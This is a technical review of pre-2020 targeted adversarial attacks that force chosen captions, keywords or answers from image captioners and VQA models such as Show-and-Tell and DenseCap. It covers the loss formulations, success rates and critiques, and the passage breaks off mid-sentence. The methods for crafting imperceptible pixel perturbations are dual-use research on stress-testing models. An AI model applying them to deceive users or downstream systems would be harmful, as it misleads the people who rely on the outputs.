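# Targeted adversarial attacks on image captioning and visual question answering before large vision-language models

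## The captioning and question-answering systems, and what counts as a targeted attack

Image captioning is the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about a picture, such as what sport it shows. From about 2014, researchers built neural networks for both tasks, and these networks shared a weakness with earlier image classifiers. Very small changes to a photograph's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give a wrong label. Researchers discovered this in 2013, as Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) recount in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

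In 2017 two groups applied the idea to systems that produce language. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, attacked a captioning system and two VQA models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a captioner. In one example, they made it caption a photograph of a stop sign with a sentence they had chosen beforehand, "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

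### How the captioners write a sentence

A captioner of that period has two parts. The encoder is a convolutional network (CNN), which turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The decoder is a recurrent network (RNN), which produces one word at a time and carries a memory, the hidden state, from each word to the next. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) took this design from machine translation, where one network encodes the source sentence and another produces the translation. They replaced the first network with a CNN.

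Their model, Show-and-Tell, works like this. The encoder turns the image $I$ into a single vector, and the decoder takes that vector as its first input. A special start word goes in next. The decoder then gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks a word, feeds it back in as the next input, gets a new set of probabilities, and goes on until it picks a special stop word. The probability of a whole sentence $S$ is the product of the probabilities of its words, which in logarithms is a sum:

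$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Here $S_0$ is the start word and $S_N$ is the stop word. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this sum large for human-written captions. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes $I$ to make the sum large for a caption unrelated to the picture.

During training, the decoder gets the correct earlier words as input at each position, which is called teacher forcing. When generating text, it gets its own earlier words instead, so one different word early on changes the input for everything after it. Picking the most likely word at each step can also miss the most likely sentence, so Vinyals and colleagues used beam search, keeping the 20 best partial sentences at every step.

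Show-and-Tell receives the image features only once, before it generates the first word. When its developers supplied them at every step, the results were worse because the network could exploit noise in the image and overfitted more easily. A second paper of the same name, by Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), came with an open-source implementation. Chen and colleagues attacked a pretrained copy of the model that used the CNN Inception-v3 as its encoder.

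Show-Attend-and-Tell, which Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Show, Attend and Tell*, brings the image back at every word. Its encoder supplies 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid over the picture. Before each word a small network scores every cell, using the cell's vector $a_i$ and the current hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ti}$. In the "soft" version of the model the decoder then receives the weighted sum

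$$\hat{z}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i$$

This mechanism is called attention. The weights depend on the words already written, so different parts of the picture matter for different words. A "hard" version samples a single cell at each step. The soft version is differentiable from end to end, so an attacker can use gradients to calculate how a small change in any pixel would change the probability of any word.

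In Show-and-Tell, an attacker can control all of the decoder's image input by controlling one vector. In Show-Attend-and-Tell, the attacker has more to control because any of the 196 vectors may receive attention weight at a later word.

DenseCap (Johnson, Karpathy and Li, 2015), the captioner that Xu and colleagues attacked, writes many short captions for one picture, one for each region of interest it finds. A CNN processes the whole image, and a localization layer proposes rectangular regions with a confidence score for each. A typical picture yields more than 17,000 proposals, and in the original tests the system kept the 300 with the highest scores. Another network condenses each of these regions into a code of 4,096 numbers, and an RNN turns the code into a phrase such as "red light". As in Show-and-Tell, the code enters the RNN only once, at the first step. An attack on DenseCap can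 therefore aim to change the regions or the captions. Xu and colleagues aimed to change the captions and tried to keep the regions as they were.

### The question-answering models

Most VQA models of the time treated the task as classification. They chose an answer from a fixed list of the most frequent answers in the training data instead of writing one word by word. Xu and colleagues put the usual length of that list at 3,000. VQA models were therefore more similar to image classifiers than captioning models were, though they took a question as input along with the image.

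The group chose two models with similar accuracy but very different architectures. *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of them, MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge. MCB turns the image and the question into vectors of 2,048 numbers each. To combine them, it approximates the products of every number in one with every number in the other, using a random projection down to 16,000 numbers, because connecting all the products to 3,000 answers would take 12.5 billion parameters. The version with attention combines the question first with each cell of an image grid, to calculate the attention weights, and then with the weighted image features, to score the answers. It uses the same network for every question.

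N2NMN, described in *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017), assembles a new network for each question from small modules such as *find*, *relocate*, *count* and *describe*. Most of the modules take an attention map over the image as input or produce one as output. An RNN processes the question and predicts a layout for the modules. For a question about how many other things are the same size as a matte ball, the layout is count(relocate(find())), which finds the ball, moves the attention to things of that size, and counts them. On the standard VQA test, N2NMN scored 64.9% and MCB 64.7% with the same kind of image features.

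Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether assembling a network for each question would make a system harder to attack. One reason to doubt this is that N2NMN predicts the layout from the question alone, so an attacker who keeps the question and changes only the pixels faces one fixed network, with gradients that run back to the image. The comparison with MCB is also not quite like for like, because the copy of MCB they attacked had extra training data from the Visual Genome dataset that N2NMN did not.

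### Targets, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is the change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $x$ to get the adversarial image $x^\star = x + \delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the one the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues write the condition for a VQA model $f$, with a question $Q$ and a target answer $y^t$, as

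$$f(x^\star, Q) = y^t \quad\text{and}\quad d(x^\star, x) \le B$$

The distance $d$ measures the size of the change, and the budget $B$ limits it. Without this limit the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture with another one.

Papers on these attacks commonly measure the size of a change to an image by its L2 or L-infinity distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. It can stay small when many values change a little. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ lets every value change by up to $\epsilon$. For an image with $n$ values, this permits an L2 distance of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, which is a reason to look at the published pictures as well as the numbers.

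The numbers are also easy to misread because each group scales pixels differently. Chen and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1 and report the plain L2 distance. Xu and colleagues use the range 0 to 255 and divide the L2 distance by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. For a 299 × 299 colour image, Inception-v3's input size, an L2 distance of 2 on Chen's scale is a root-mean-square change of about half a step out of 255. Xu and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of up to 20 steps, though their average was below 10.

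Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has only part of it, which in the captioning work usually means the encoder. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of the weights. Some black-box attackers can send the model images and observe its outputs. Others cannot, so they build the adversarial image on a different model and hope it also works on the intended one. Akhtar and colleagues call an adversarial image's ability to work across models transferability. They dislike the term "gray-box" because partial knowledge can still be extensive, and prefer "restricted knowledge white-box". Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both worked mainly in the white-box setting.

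### The attack on classifiers that they started from

Both groups built on an attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) had described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. The problem is to find the smallest $\delta$ for which a classifier gives $x + \delta$ the target label $t$. Standard optimizers handle this badly, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement with a penalty and minimized

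$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $f$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. The attack runs gradient descent, the method that trains networks, on the pixels and leaves the weights fixed.

They tried seven versions of $f$. The one they settled on is a margin loss, which compares the logit $Z_t$ of the target with the logit of its strongest rival:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

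While a rival scores higher than the target, $f$ is positive, and minimizing it raises the target's score and lowers the rival's. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, $f$ is flat and only the distance term matters, so the remaining optimization steps shrink the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident wrong answer.

In tests on handwritten digits, with the hardest target label for each image, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the margin was computed on logits and 18% when the same margin was computed on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner attributed the problem with probability-based losses to the softmax. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely responds to changes in the pixels, so $c$ has to be enormous for the search to make progress. Slightly farther from the image, the gradient grows exponentially, and the same $c$ makes the margin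 term overwhelm the distance term.

If the constant $c$ is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the perturbation grows, so the attack runs a binary search for the smallest value that works. To keep pixels within their legal range, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimized over $w$. The attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried, including on networks with defensive distillation, which had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

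This method makes the perturbation as small as possible without setting a fixed limit, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the average distance between the original and altered images. Chen and colleagues kept this approach. In their VQA attack, Xu and colleagues set a bound and penalized only distances above it.

### Why captions looked harder, and how to score them

Chen and colleagues called attacking a captioner "strictly harder" than attacking a classifier. ImageNet, the usual test for classifiers, has 1,000 labels, whereas a captioner with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could in principle produce $10^{40}$ different ten-word strings. Treating each caption as a class would give far more classes than training images. Many captions also mean the same thing, so they are not usefully separate classes. Researchers had also studied attacks on RNNs much less than attacks on CNNs.

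A targeted attack on a captioner is easier than the number of possible captions suggests. Given the earlier words, the captioner chooses each word from about 10,000, which is a large but familiar kind of classification problem, and the attacker has gradients for all the positions at once. Chen and colleagues forced the exact target sentence in more than 95% of their attempts. They took their targets from captions that the same model had produced for other photographs, which made the task fairer, or easier, because a captioner can only write the sort of sentence it has learned from its training captions.

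Many captions can share a meaning, which is mostly a problem for scoring attacks. Under exact match, an attack succeeds only if the output equals the target word for word. In the earlier teddy bear example, if the target has the bear "laying" on top of the bed and the model writes "sitting", the attack counts as a failure, although the output is nearly what the attacker wanted.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives partial credit. It calculates the share of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three or four words, that also occur in the reference sentence. BLEU-n is the geometric mean of these shares for runs of length 1 to n. For the sitting bear, nine of the ten words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.9. The shares for longer runs are 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, so BLEU-4 is about 0.66. BLEU-1 ignores word order, so "a man chasing a dog" scores a perfect 1 against "a dog chasing a man".

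METEOR also comes from translation research, and it can match words by stem or synonym. Johnson and colleagues chose it for DenseCap because it had agreed best with human judgments when there were few reference sentences. Xu and colleagues reused some of their thresholds, counting a caption as a match if it scored above 0.15, 0.2 or 0.25. A caption can pass at 0.15 with a fairly loose resemblance to the target, since DenseCap's own captions averaged between 0.26 and 0.31 against descriptions written by people. VQA needs no similarity threshold, because an attack succeeds only if the model's answer is the target entry on the list.

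### Who was first

Xu and colleagues posted their paper in September 2017, and Chen and colleagues posted theirs in December. Neither paper cites the other. Both groups said that, to the best of their knowledge, their work was the first of its kind. Xu and colleagues claimed the first study of adversarial examples against vision-language models, and Chen and colleagues claimed "the very first work on crafting adversarial examples for image captioning". The second claim is wrong if taken literally, because Xu and colleagues had already made DenseCap, a captioning model, produce chosen captions. It holds if captioning means writing one sentence for the whole picture.

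## White-box experiments that force a whole caption

Chen and colleagues presented their attack, Show-and-Fool, at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2018. It closely follows Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers. The main change is that the term measuring how far the model is from the wanted output has to cover a whole sentence.

### The objective and the search for a small change

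For an image $I$ with pixel values between −1 and 1, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \text{loss}(I+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad I+\delta \in [-1,1]^n$$

As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the constant $c$ sets the balance between a low loss and a small change.

To keep the pixels in range, Chen and colleagues adapt Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution. They compute $y = \operatorname{arctanh}(I)$ once, write the altered image as $\tanh(w+y)$, and optimize over $w$:

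$$\min_{w}\; c \cdot \text{loss}(\tanh(w+y)) + \|\tanh(w+y)-\tanh(y)\|_2^2$$

At $w = 0$ this is the original image. A pixel at 0.9 has a $y$ of about 1.47. Raising its $w$ to 1 moves the pixel to about 0.986, and raising it to 10 brings the pixel closer to 1 but not past it. Pixels that are already nearly black or white change slowly with $w$, because tanh is almost flat there.

The attack runs Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 1,000 steps per round. It starts with $c = 1$ and multiplies $c$ by ten each round until it finds an image that works. It then tries the midpoint between a value that worked and one that failed, for five rounds in all. Each round took about 38 seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card, so five rounds take a little over three minutes.

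### Two ways to measure the distance to a sentence

Chen and colleagues tested two losses. The log-probability loss is the captioner's training objective with the target caption in place of the correct one:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{log-prob}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

The attack uses teacher forcing, which feeds the decoder the words of the target caption instead of its own predictions. With the teddy bear caption as the target, the term for "bear" measures how likely "bear" is after "a brown teddy", even while the captioner would still write about a stop sign. This keeps the whole calculation differentiable, because the decoder doesn't have to pick words during the attack, a discrete step with no gradient. Every word in the target, including the last ones, also influences the changes to the pixels from the first step.

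The margin loss applies Carlini and Wagner's comparison of logits at each position. With $z_t^{(k)}$ for the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, it is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

The cut-off $\kappa$ was 1 in the main experiments. The decoder's inputs are again the target's earlier words.

A toy example shows how each of the two losses distributes its gradient across a caption. The caption has three positions, with only two candidate words at each. The "pull" at a position is the size of the gradient on the target word's logit.

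| Target's logit | Rival's logit | Margin term | Margin pull | Log-probability term | Log-probability pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 9.0 | 5.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At the first position, the rival leads by 0.8, so the margin loss pushes the target's score up and the rival's down. At the second, the target already leads, but by less than 1, so the loss keeps pushing the scores in the same directions. At the third, the target leads by 3.5, so the cut-off holds that term at −1 and the position contributes no gradient unless the target's lead falls below 1. The log-probability loss has no cut-off, but its gradient shrinks as the target becomes more likely.

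The three margin terms add up to −0.6, but the captioner would still output the wrong word at the first position. A low total does not prove that the attack has worked, so the attacker has to run the captioner on the altered image and read the caption.

### The dispute over the normalizer

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, made two criticisms of this method. They are a different team from the one that attacked DenseCap, and their own attack can also force a partial caption. One of their criticisms concerns a step in the derivation of the margin loss. By the definition of softmax, the log-probability of a target word is

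$$\log p(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1}) = z_t^{(S_t)} - \log \sum_{k} \exp\big(z_t^{(k)}\big)$$

The last term is the normalizer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen and colleagues called it a constant and concluded that maximizing the caption's probability amounts to maximizing the sum of its logits. Xu, Wu and colleagues objected that the normalizer depends on the perturbation.

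They are right, as the first position of the toy example shows. The target has a logit of 6.2 and the rival 7.0, so the target's probability is 0.31. Suppose a change to the image raises the target's logit to 8.2 and the rival's to 10.0. This would improve the objective of an attack on raw logits, because the target's logit rises by 2, but the target's probability falls to 0.14. The normalizer is constant only when comparing candidates for the next word, with the image and the earlier words fixed.

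The mistake does not carry over to the losses that Chen and colleagues used, however. The margin loss subtracts one logit from another at the same position, so the normalizer cancels:

$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = z^{(a)} - z^{(b)}$$

A margin between logits equals the margin between the corresponding log-probabilities. The log-probability loss includes the full normalizer. Raw logits appear as an intermediate step in the derivation, but neither loss maximizes them.

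Xu, Wu and colleagues compared raw logits, the margin loss and their own likelihood method by attacking one trained copy of Show-and-Tell with 1,000 images and five target captions for each. They fixed the trade-off between loss and distortion instead of searching for it as Show-and-Fool does, which probably lowered all the success rates. Maximizing raw logits forced the exact caption in 52.3% of cases, compared with 65.9% for the margin loss and 71.3% for the likelihood method.

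The results support the criticism of raw logits. They are weaker evidence for a new method, because when the target fixes every word, the likelihood method maximizes the caption's log-probability minus a penalty on the size of the change, which is the log-probability loss Chen and colleagues already had. The likelihood method also used larger perturbations, with a mean L2 size of 2.35, compared with 1.52 for raw logits and 1.74 for the margin loss on the same scale. Xu, Wu and colleagues warned that the results do not settle which method is better.

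### Whether the target's own words are the right input

Their other criticism concerns teacher forcing. The margin loss compares the target word with its rivals assuming that all the earlier words come from the target caption, but when a captioner runs, it receives the words it has just generated. Xu, Wu and colleagues proposed a margin between whole sentences instead, which compares the target caption with a strong rival caption that the model builds from its own words. In the same test, this version succeeded in 50.0% of cases, fewer than the simpler margin loss.

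If the captioner uses greedy decoding, meaning that it always takes the single most likely next word, teacher forcing is enough. Suppose that under teacher forcing the target word has the highest logit at every position from 1 to $N$, stop word included. The proof that the captioner must then write the target goes by induction:

1. At position 1 the decoder has the image and the start word as input. Teacher forcing supplies exactly the same input, so the logits are the same and the decoder picks $S_1$.
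2. Suppose the decoder has written $S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}$. Its inputs so far are the ones that teacher forcing supplied, so its hidden state and its logits are also the same. The target word $S_t$ has the highest logit, and the decoder picks it.
3. This holds up to position $N$, where the decoder picks the stop word and the caption ends.

Once the attack succeeds, the captioner never writes a wrong word, so it doesn't matter what it would have done after one. The criticism has more force while the attack is unfinished. If the target word is still not the captioner's top choice at the third position, the captioner writes a different word there, and the terms from the fourth word onwards apply to a sentence it is not writing. One wrong word can then spoil the caption even if the terms for all the other words look good.

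The log-probability loss includes the stop word, but the margin loss as Chen and colleagues print it ends at position $N-1$ and so leaves it out. A captioner could then satisfy every term in the margin loss and still add words after the target caption. This is a realistic concern because the captioner treats a full stop as a word. After one of their attacks on a photograph of an elephant, the two most likely captions were "A black and white photo of a group of people" with and without the full stop. Which caption ranks higher depends on whether the full stop or the stop word is more likely at the position that the printed formula omits.

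The guarantee does not hold for beam search, even when every target word is the most likely at its position, because beam search ranks whole sentences by their total probability. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) describes greedy decoding as the special case of a beam of one. Suppose the first word of a two-word target has a probability of 0.5 and a rival word has 0.4. The target's second word is the most likely to follow its first, with a probability of 0.3, but one word has a probability of 0.9 after the rival. Greedy decoding outputs the target. A beam of two or more also follows the rival and outputs its sentence instead, because that sentence has a total probability of 0.36 and the target has 0.15. Teacher forcing never computes the probabilities of words that follow the rival, so neither loss can directly measure this problem.

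The guarantee returns if the target caption has more than half of all the probability. Each of its beginnings then also has more than half and stays at the top of the list, so the caption is always chosen. But captions rarely have that much probability. In an example from Shallue's documentation for Show-and-Tell's open-source code, the best caption for a picture of a surfer has a probability of 0.040 and the runner-up 0.017. A cut-off of 1 does not guarantee a majority either. A lead of 1 over a single rival gives a probability of 0.73, and ten such positions multiply to about 0.04.

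Show-and-Tell's decoder uses beam search. One version of its captioning code, TensorFlow's *caption_generator.py* (2016), has a default beam size of three and ranks sentences by total log-probability, with no correction for length. The log-probability loss raises this same total, which is one argument for preferring that loss to the margin loss on this captioner.

Chen and colleagues did not rely on the guarantee. Their released code lets users set the beam size, and their examples list the three best captions for each image, which greedy decoding cannot produce. They counted an attack as successful only when the model produced the target caption.

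### How often Show-and-Fool worked

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues chose 1,000 images at random from the validation set of MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. The target for each image was Show-and-Tell's caption for another randomly chosen validation image. With the margin loss, the attack produced the target caption word for word in 95.8% of cases. Successful attacks changed the image by a mean L2 distance of 2.213 on their scale.

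In one example, the photograph shows a man with a racquet on a tennis court, and the target caption was "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom". After the attack, the second- and third-ranked captions were also about a woman brushing her teeth, one of them in front of a bathroom mirror, even though the loss rewarded only the target sentence. This is probably because the attack moved Show-and-Tell's single image vector towards the features of a bathroom scene, which made similar captions more likely too.

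Most of the 42 failures were near misses. Chen and colleagues compared the five best captions for each failed image with the target, at each value of $c$ from 1 to 10,000. At $c = 10$, the average BLEU-4 was 0.415 and the average METEOR was 0.407. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues on MSCOCO, random captions scored 0.046 and 0.090. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because those tests scored captions against several human descriptions instead of a single target.

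Allowing more distortion did not help with these images. Raising $c$ from 10 to 10,000 increased the mean size of the change from 3.40 to 23.31, but the scores barely moved. The attack seems to have got stuck on a few words.

On this captioner, the simpler log-probability loss was at least as good as the margin loss. Its exact success rate was 95.4%, a difference of four images in 1,000, which is too small to be meaningful. Its perturbations were about 16% smaller, with a mean of 1.858, and when it failed, the captions were closer to the target, with a METEOR of 0.493 at $c = 10$.

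Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommended the margin loss for testing captioners in general. They argued that the derivative of a softmax probability, $p(1-p)$, vanishes when $p$ is close to 0, as it may be in a model with defensive distillation. This is a good argument against a loss written in probabilities, but it does not apply in the same way to one written in log probabilities. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the target's logit is $-(1-p)$, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely, the same as for the margin loss. Rounding can still cause trouble if the software turns a tiny probability into zero before taking the logarithm. Otherwise the log-probability loss has a usable gradient even when the target is very unlikely, which fits the results.

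### The attack on DenseCap

In their 2017 attack on DenseCap, Xu and colleagues used the model's own training loss to change the captions without moving the regions. They took the correct regions for an image, gave each one the same target caption, and used the result as the correct answer when computing the loss. They then changed the pixels to minimize this loss plus a penalty on the distance from the original image. Four of the loss's five terms are for finding regions, and these held the regions in place. The fifth is for the RNN that writes the captions, and it pulled every caption towards the target.

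They built three test sets from Visual Genome, a dataset of images with a description for each region. Two sets had 5,000 pairs each, one combining five target captions with 1,000 images and the other combining 1,000 target captions with five images. The third had 100 images that DenseCap captioned correctly, for which they picked unrelated target captions by hand.

An attack counted as a success if at least one of DenseCap's five most confident captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. The attack succeeded for 99.65% of pairs in the set with five targets and 97.24% in the set with 1,000. It failed on one image in the hand-picked set. All 17 failures in the five-target set had the target "white clouds in blue sky", so they had more to do with the caption than with the images. The paper also mentions 148 failures in the set with 1,000 targets, which would make the success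 rate there 97.04%.

This test is lenient, because four of the five captions can be wrong and the fifth only has to loosely resemble the target. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the target was "this is an outside scene". The top caption was "a scene outside", and the next four included mentions of a train on the tracks and walls made of glass.

Exact matches were much rarer. On average across the five targets, more than 30% of the top captions matched word for word. For three of the five, the most confident caption was an exact match on more than half of the images. Show-and-Fool's 95.8% is for exact matches only, so the two papers' headline rates are not comparable. DenseCap's lower exact rate is not surprising, since one perturbation had to change the captions of many regions at once. Xu and colleagues also pointed to randomness inside DenseCap, which can give different results for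 the same image on different runs.

The evidence that the regions stayed in place comes from individual examples. In one picture, DenseCap still drew its boxes around the plates but labelled them all "a window on a building". For four of the five targets tried on one photograph, the top region was the same tree on the left, with a different caption each time. Some researchers had hoped that a model that locates objects first would be harder to fool. The experiment was meant to test this, and in these examples the model still located the objects but described them wrongly.

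### What the choice of targets leaves untested

Because Chen and colleagues took their targets from the captioner's own output, their 95.8% describes only sentences of a kind that Show-and-Tell writes anyway.

That range is narrow. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their model's best captions repeated a training caption word for word with a beam size of 20, and 60% with a beam size of three. Many of the targets were therefore probably training captions that the model had to some extent memorized. Most generated captions also begin with "a", so the attack usually doesn't need to change the first word. Other targets are impossible, because no change to the pixels can make a decoder produce a word outside its vocabulary. In Vinyals and colleagues' experiments, the vocabulary held only words that occurred at least five times in the training captions.

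Some captions fall between the memorized sentences and the impossible ones. They use known words in unfamiliar ways, as in a false statement about a particular person or an instruction to the reader. An attacker might well want such a caption, but the main experiment doesn't measure how often one would work. The DenseCap experiment goes a little further, because Xu and colleagues took their 1,000 targets from the dataset rather than the model. But those targets are short, ordinary phrases, and the high success rate depends on the loose METEOR test.

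Xu, Wu and colleagues tested unfamiliar grammar by giving three captioners target sentences that were passive or contained attributive clauses. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive; Show-and-Tell and a third captioner, trained with reinforcement learning, used the active voice. None produced an attributive clause. The team calls this a simple test and shows one example of each kind, so the results don't establish a failure rate. Their attack made Show-Attend-and-Tell produce the complete target caption more than 99% of the time when the targets came from that model's own output.

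## White-box experiments that force only some of the words

An attacker may need only certain words in the caption, such as "dog" for an image with no dog in it. Chen and colleagues gave Show-and-Fool a second mode, in which the target is a set of keywords that must all appear in the caption, in any order and with any other words around them. Xu, Wu and colleagues later attacked captioners with partial captions, which fix the words at certain positions and leave the other positions free.

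### Keywords at any position

The margin loss for a whole caption compares the target word with its strongest rival at every position. A keyword has no set position, so Chen and colleagues compute its margin at all positions and keep only the smallest, where the keyword is closest to winning. For keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$ the loss is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{keyword}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t} \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}$$

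Again, $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, and $\kappa$ is the lead at which the loss stops decreasing. The gradient for each keyword comes from a single position, which can change as the image changes.

The logits at a position depend on the words before it. There is no target sentence to supply those words through teacher forcing, so the attack starts from the caption that the model writes for the original photograph, such as "A cake that is sitting on a table". For five steps, it feeds these words to the decoder, computes the loss and changes the pixels. Then it runs the captioner on the altered image and uses the new caption as input for the next five steps. If "dog" has replaced "cake" in the new caption, the logits at later positions now depend on "dog". The input can be out of date between caption updates, so a keyword may have the highest logit at a late position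 under the old caption and still be missing from the new one.

Two keywords can also compete for the same position. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, "dog" and "cat" are the two likeliest choices for the second word. The caption can begin "A dog" or "A cat", but it cannot have both words in one place. Some invented logits show how this stalls the attack:

| Position | "dog" | "cat" | Best other word |
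|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Both keywords have their smallest margin at position 2, where the term for "dog" is −0.1 and the term for "cat" is 0.1. The terms sum to zero, and the sum stays zero if either logit changes slightly, because one term rises by as much as the other falls. The two gradients cancel, so nothing moves the attack towards a caption with both animals.

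Chen and colleagues solved this with a gate. Where one keyword is already the top word, the gate replaces the margin of every other keyword with a large constant $A$:

$$g_{t,j}(x) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if the top word at position } t \text{ is a keyword other than } K_j \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the gate excludes "cat" from position 2, so the smallest margin for "cat" is now 3.0, at position 5. The attack raises the score of "cat" at position 5 and keeps strengthening "dog" at position 2. With "frisbee" as a third keyword, the altered cake photograph got the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

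For each of 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues took the target words from Show-and-Tell's caption for another image, as in the whole-caption experiment, but used only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They also tested a log-probability version, which raises each keyword's probability at the position where that probability is already highest. The table compares both versions with the whole-caption attack. The size of the change is the mean L2 distance over successful attacks, with pixel values between −1 and 1.

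| Target | Success, margin loss | Size of change | Success, log-probability loss | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |

Forcing one keyword requires a much smaller change to the image than forcing a whole caption, but forcing two or three keywords requires a larger one. This is surprising because any image that produces the whole caption also produces every keyword in it. The extra distortion probably comes from the search, which has to find a sentence that contains the keywords and can change where it tries to place each one. An attacker who has a suitable sentence in mind may do better to target the whole sentence.

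When the attack failed to force all three keywords, it usually still forced some of them. At the highest value of the constant $c$, every failed caption contained at least one of the keywords and 58.6% contained two. The test was fairly easy, however, because the keywords came from a single caption and so already fit together. With the keywords "meat", "white" and "topped", for example, the attack made the model caption an image of a street clock "A white plate topped with broccoli and meat". The test didn't measure how often the attack could combine words that rarely occur together.

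### A claimed improvement with complex numbers

*Fooled by Imagination* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported slightly higher rates on Show-and-Tell, at 97.9% for one keyword, 98.1% for two and 96.3% for three. The attack works on the features the captioner computes just before it scores the words. Unlike Show-and-Fool, it requires the attacker to choose roughly where in the caption each keyword should go.

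An ordinary attack of this kind would minimize the squared distance between $E_a$, the features for the altered image, and $E_t$, the features for the target:

$$(E_a - E_t)^2 = E_a^2 + E_t^2 - 2E_aE_t$$

Zhang and colleagues multiply the target's features by the imaginary unit $i$, with the aim of making the perturbation harder to see. They then minimize the size of the resulting complex number:

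$$|(iE_t - E_a)^2| = E_a^2 + E_t^2$$

The missing term, $-2E_aE_t$, is the one that pulls the image towards the target. If $E_a$ is 2, the ordinary squared distance is 1 for a target of 3 and 25 for a target of −3, whereas the complex version gives 13 for both. As printed, the loss does not steer the caption towards one keyword rather than another, so it cannot explain the success rates.

The comparison with Show-and-Fool has problems too. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of Show-and-Tell with a VGG-16 encoder, but the keyword rates they list for Show-and-Fool are the ones Chen and colleagues had published for Inception-v3. They also report a BLEU-4 of 0.801 for their whole-caption attack and 0.417 for Show-and-Fool, but all four BLEU scores in their Show-and-Fool column exactly match the scores that Chen and colleagues gave for only their failed attacks. The paper is therefore poor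 evidence that complex numbers help.

### Partial captions and the free words

A partial caption is a stricter target than a set of keywords, because each fixed word has to appear at an exact position. Take the target "a ___ sleeping", where the captioner may write anything in the gap. Let $S_O$ stand for the fixed words and $S_H$ for the free ones. The probability that the caption fits the target is the sum over every way of filling the gaps:

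$$P(S_O \mid I+\delta) = \sum_{S_H} P(S_O, S_H \mid I+\delta)$$

Statisticians call the free words hidden variables, because the model requires values for them that the target doesn't specify. Xu, Wu and colleagues look for the $\delta$ that maximizes $\ln P(S_O \mid I+\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$. A larger $\lambda$ favours smaller changes to the image.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and three gaps, the sum has $10^{12}$ terms. The first of their two methods, generalized expectation-maximization (GEM), avoids computing it directly. It uses a distribution $q$ over the free words, which can be any distribution at all, and the inequality

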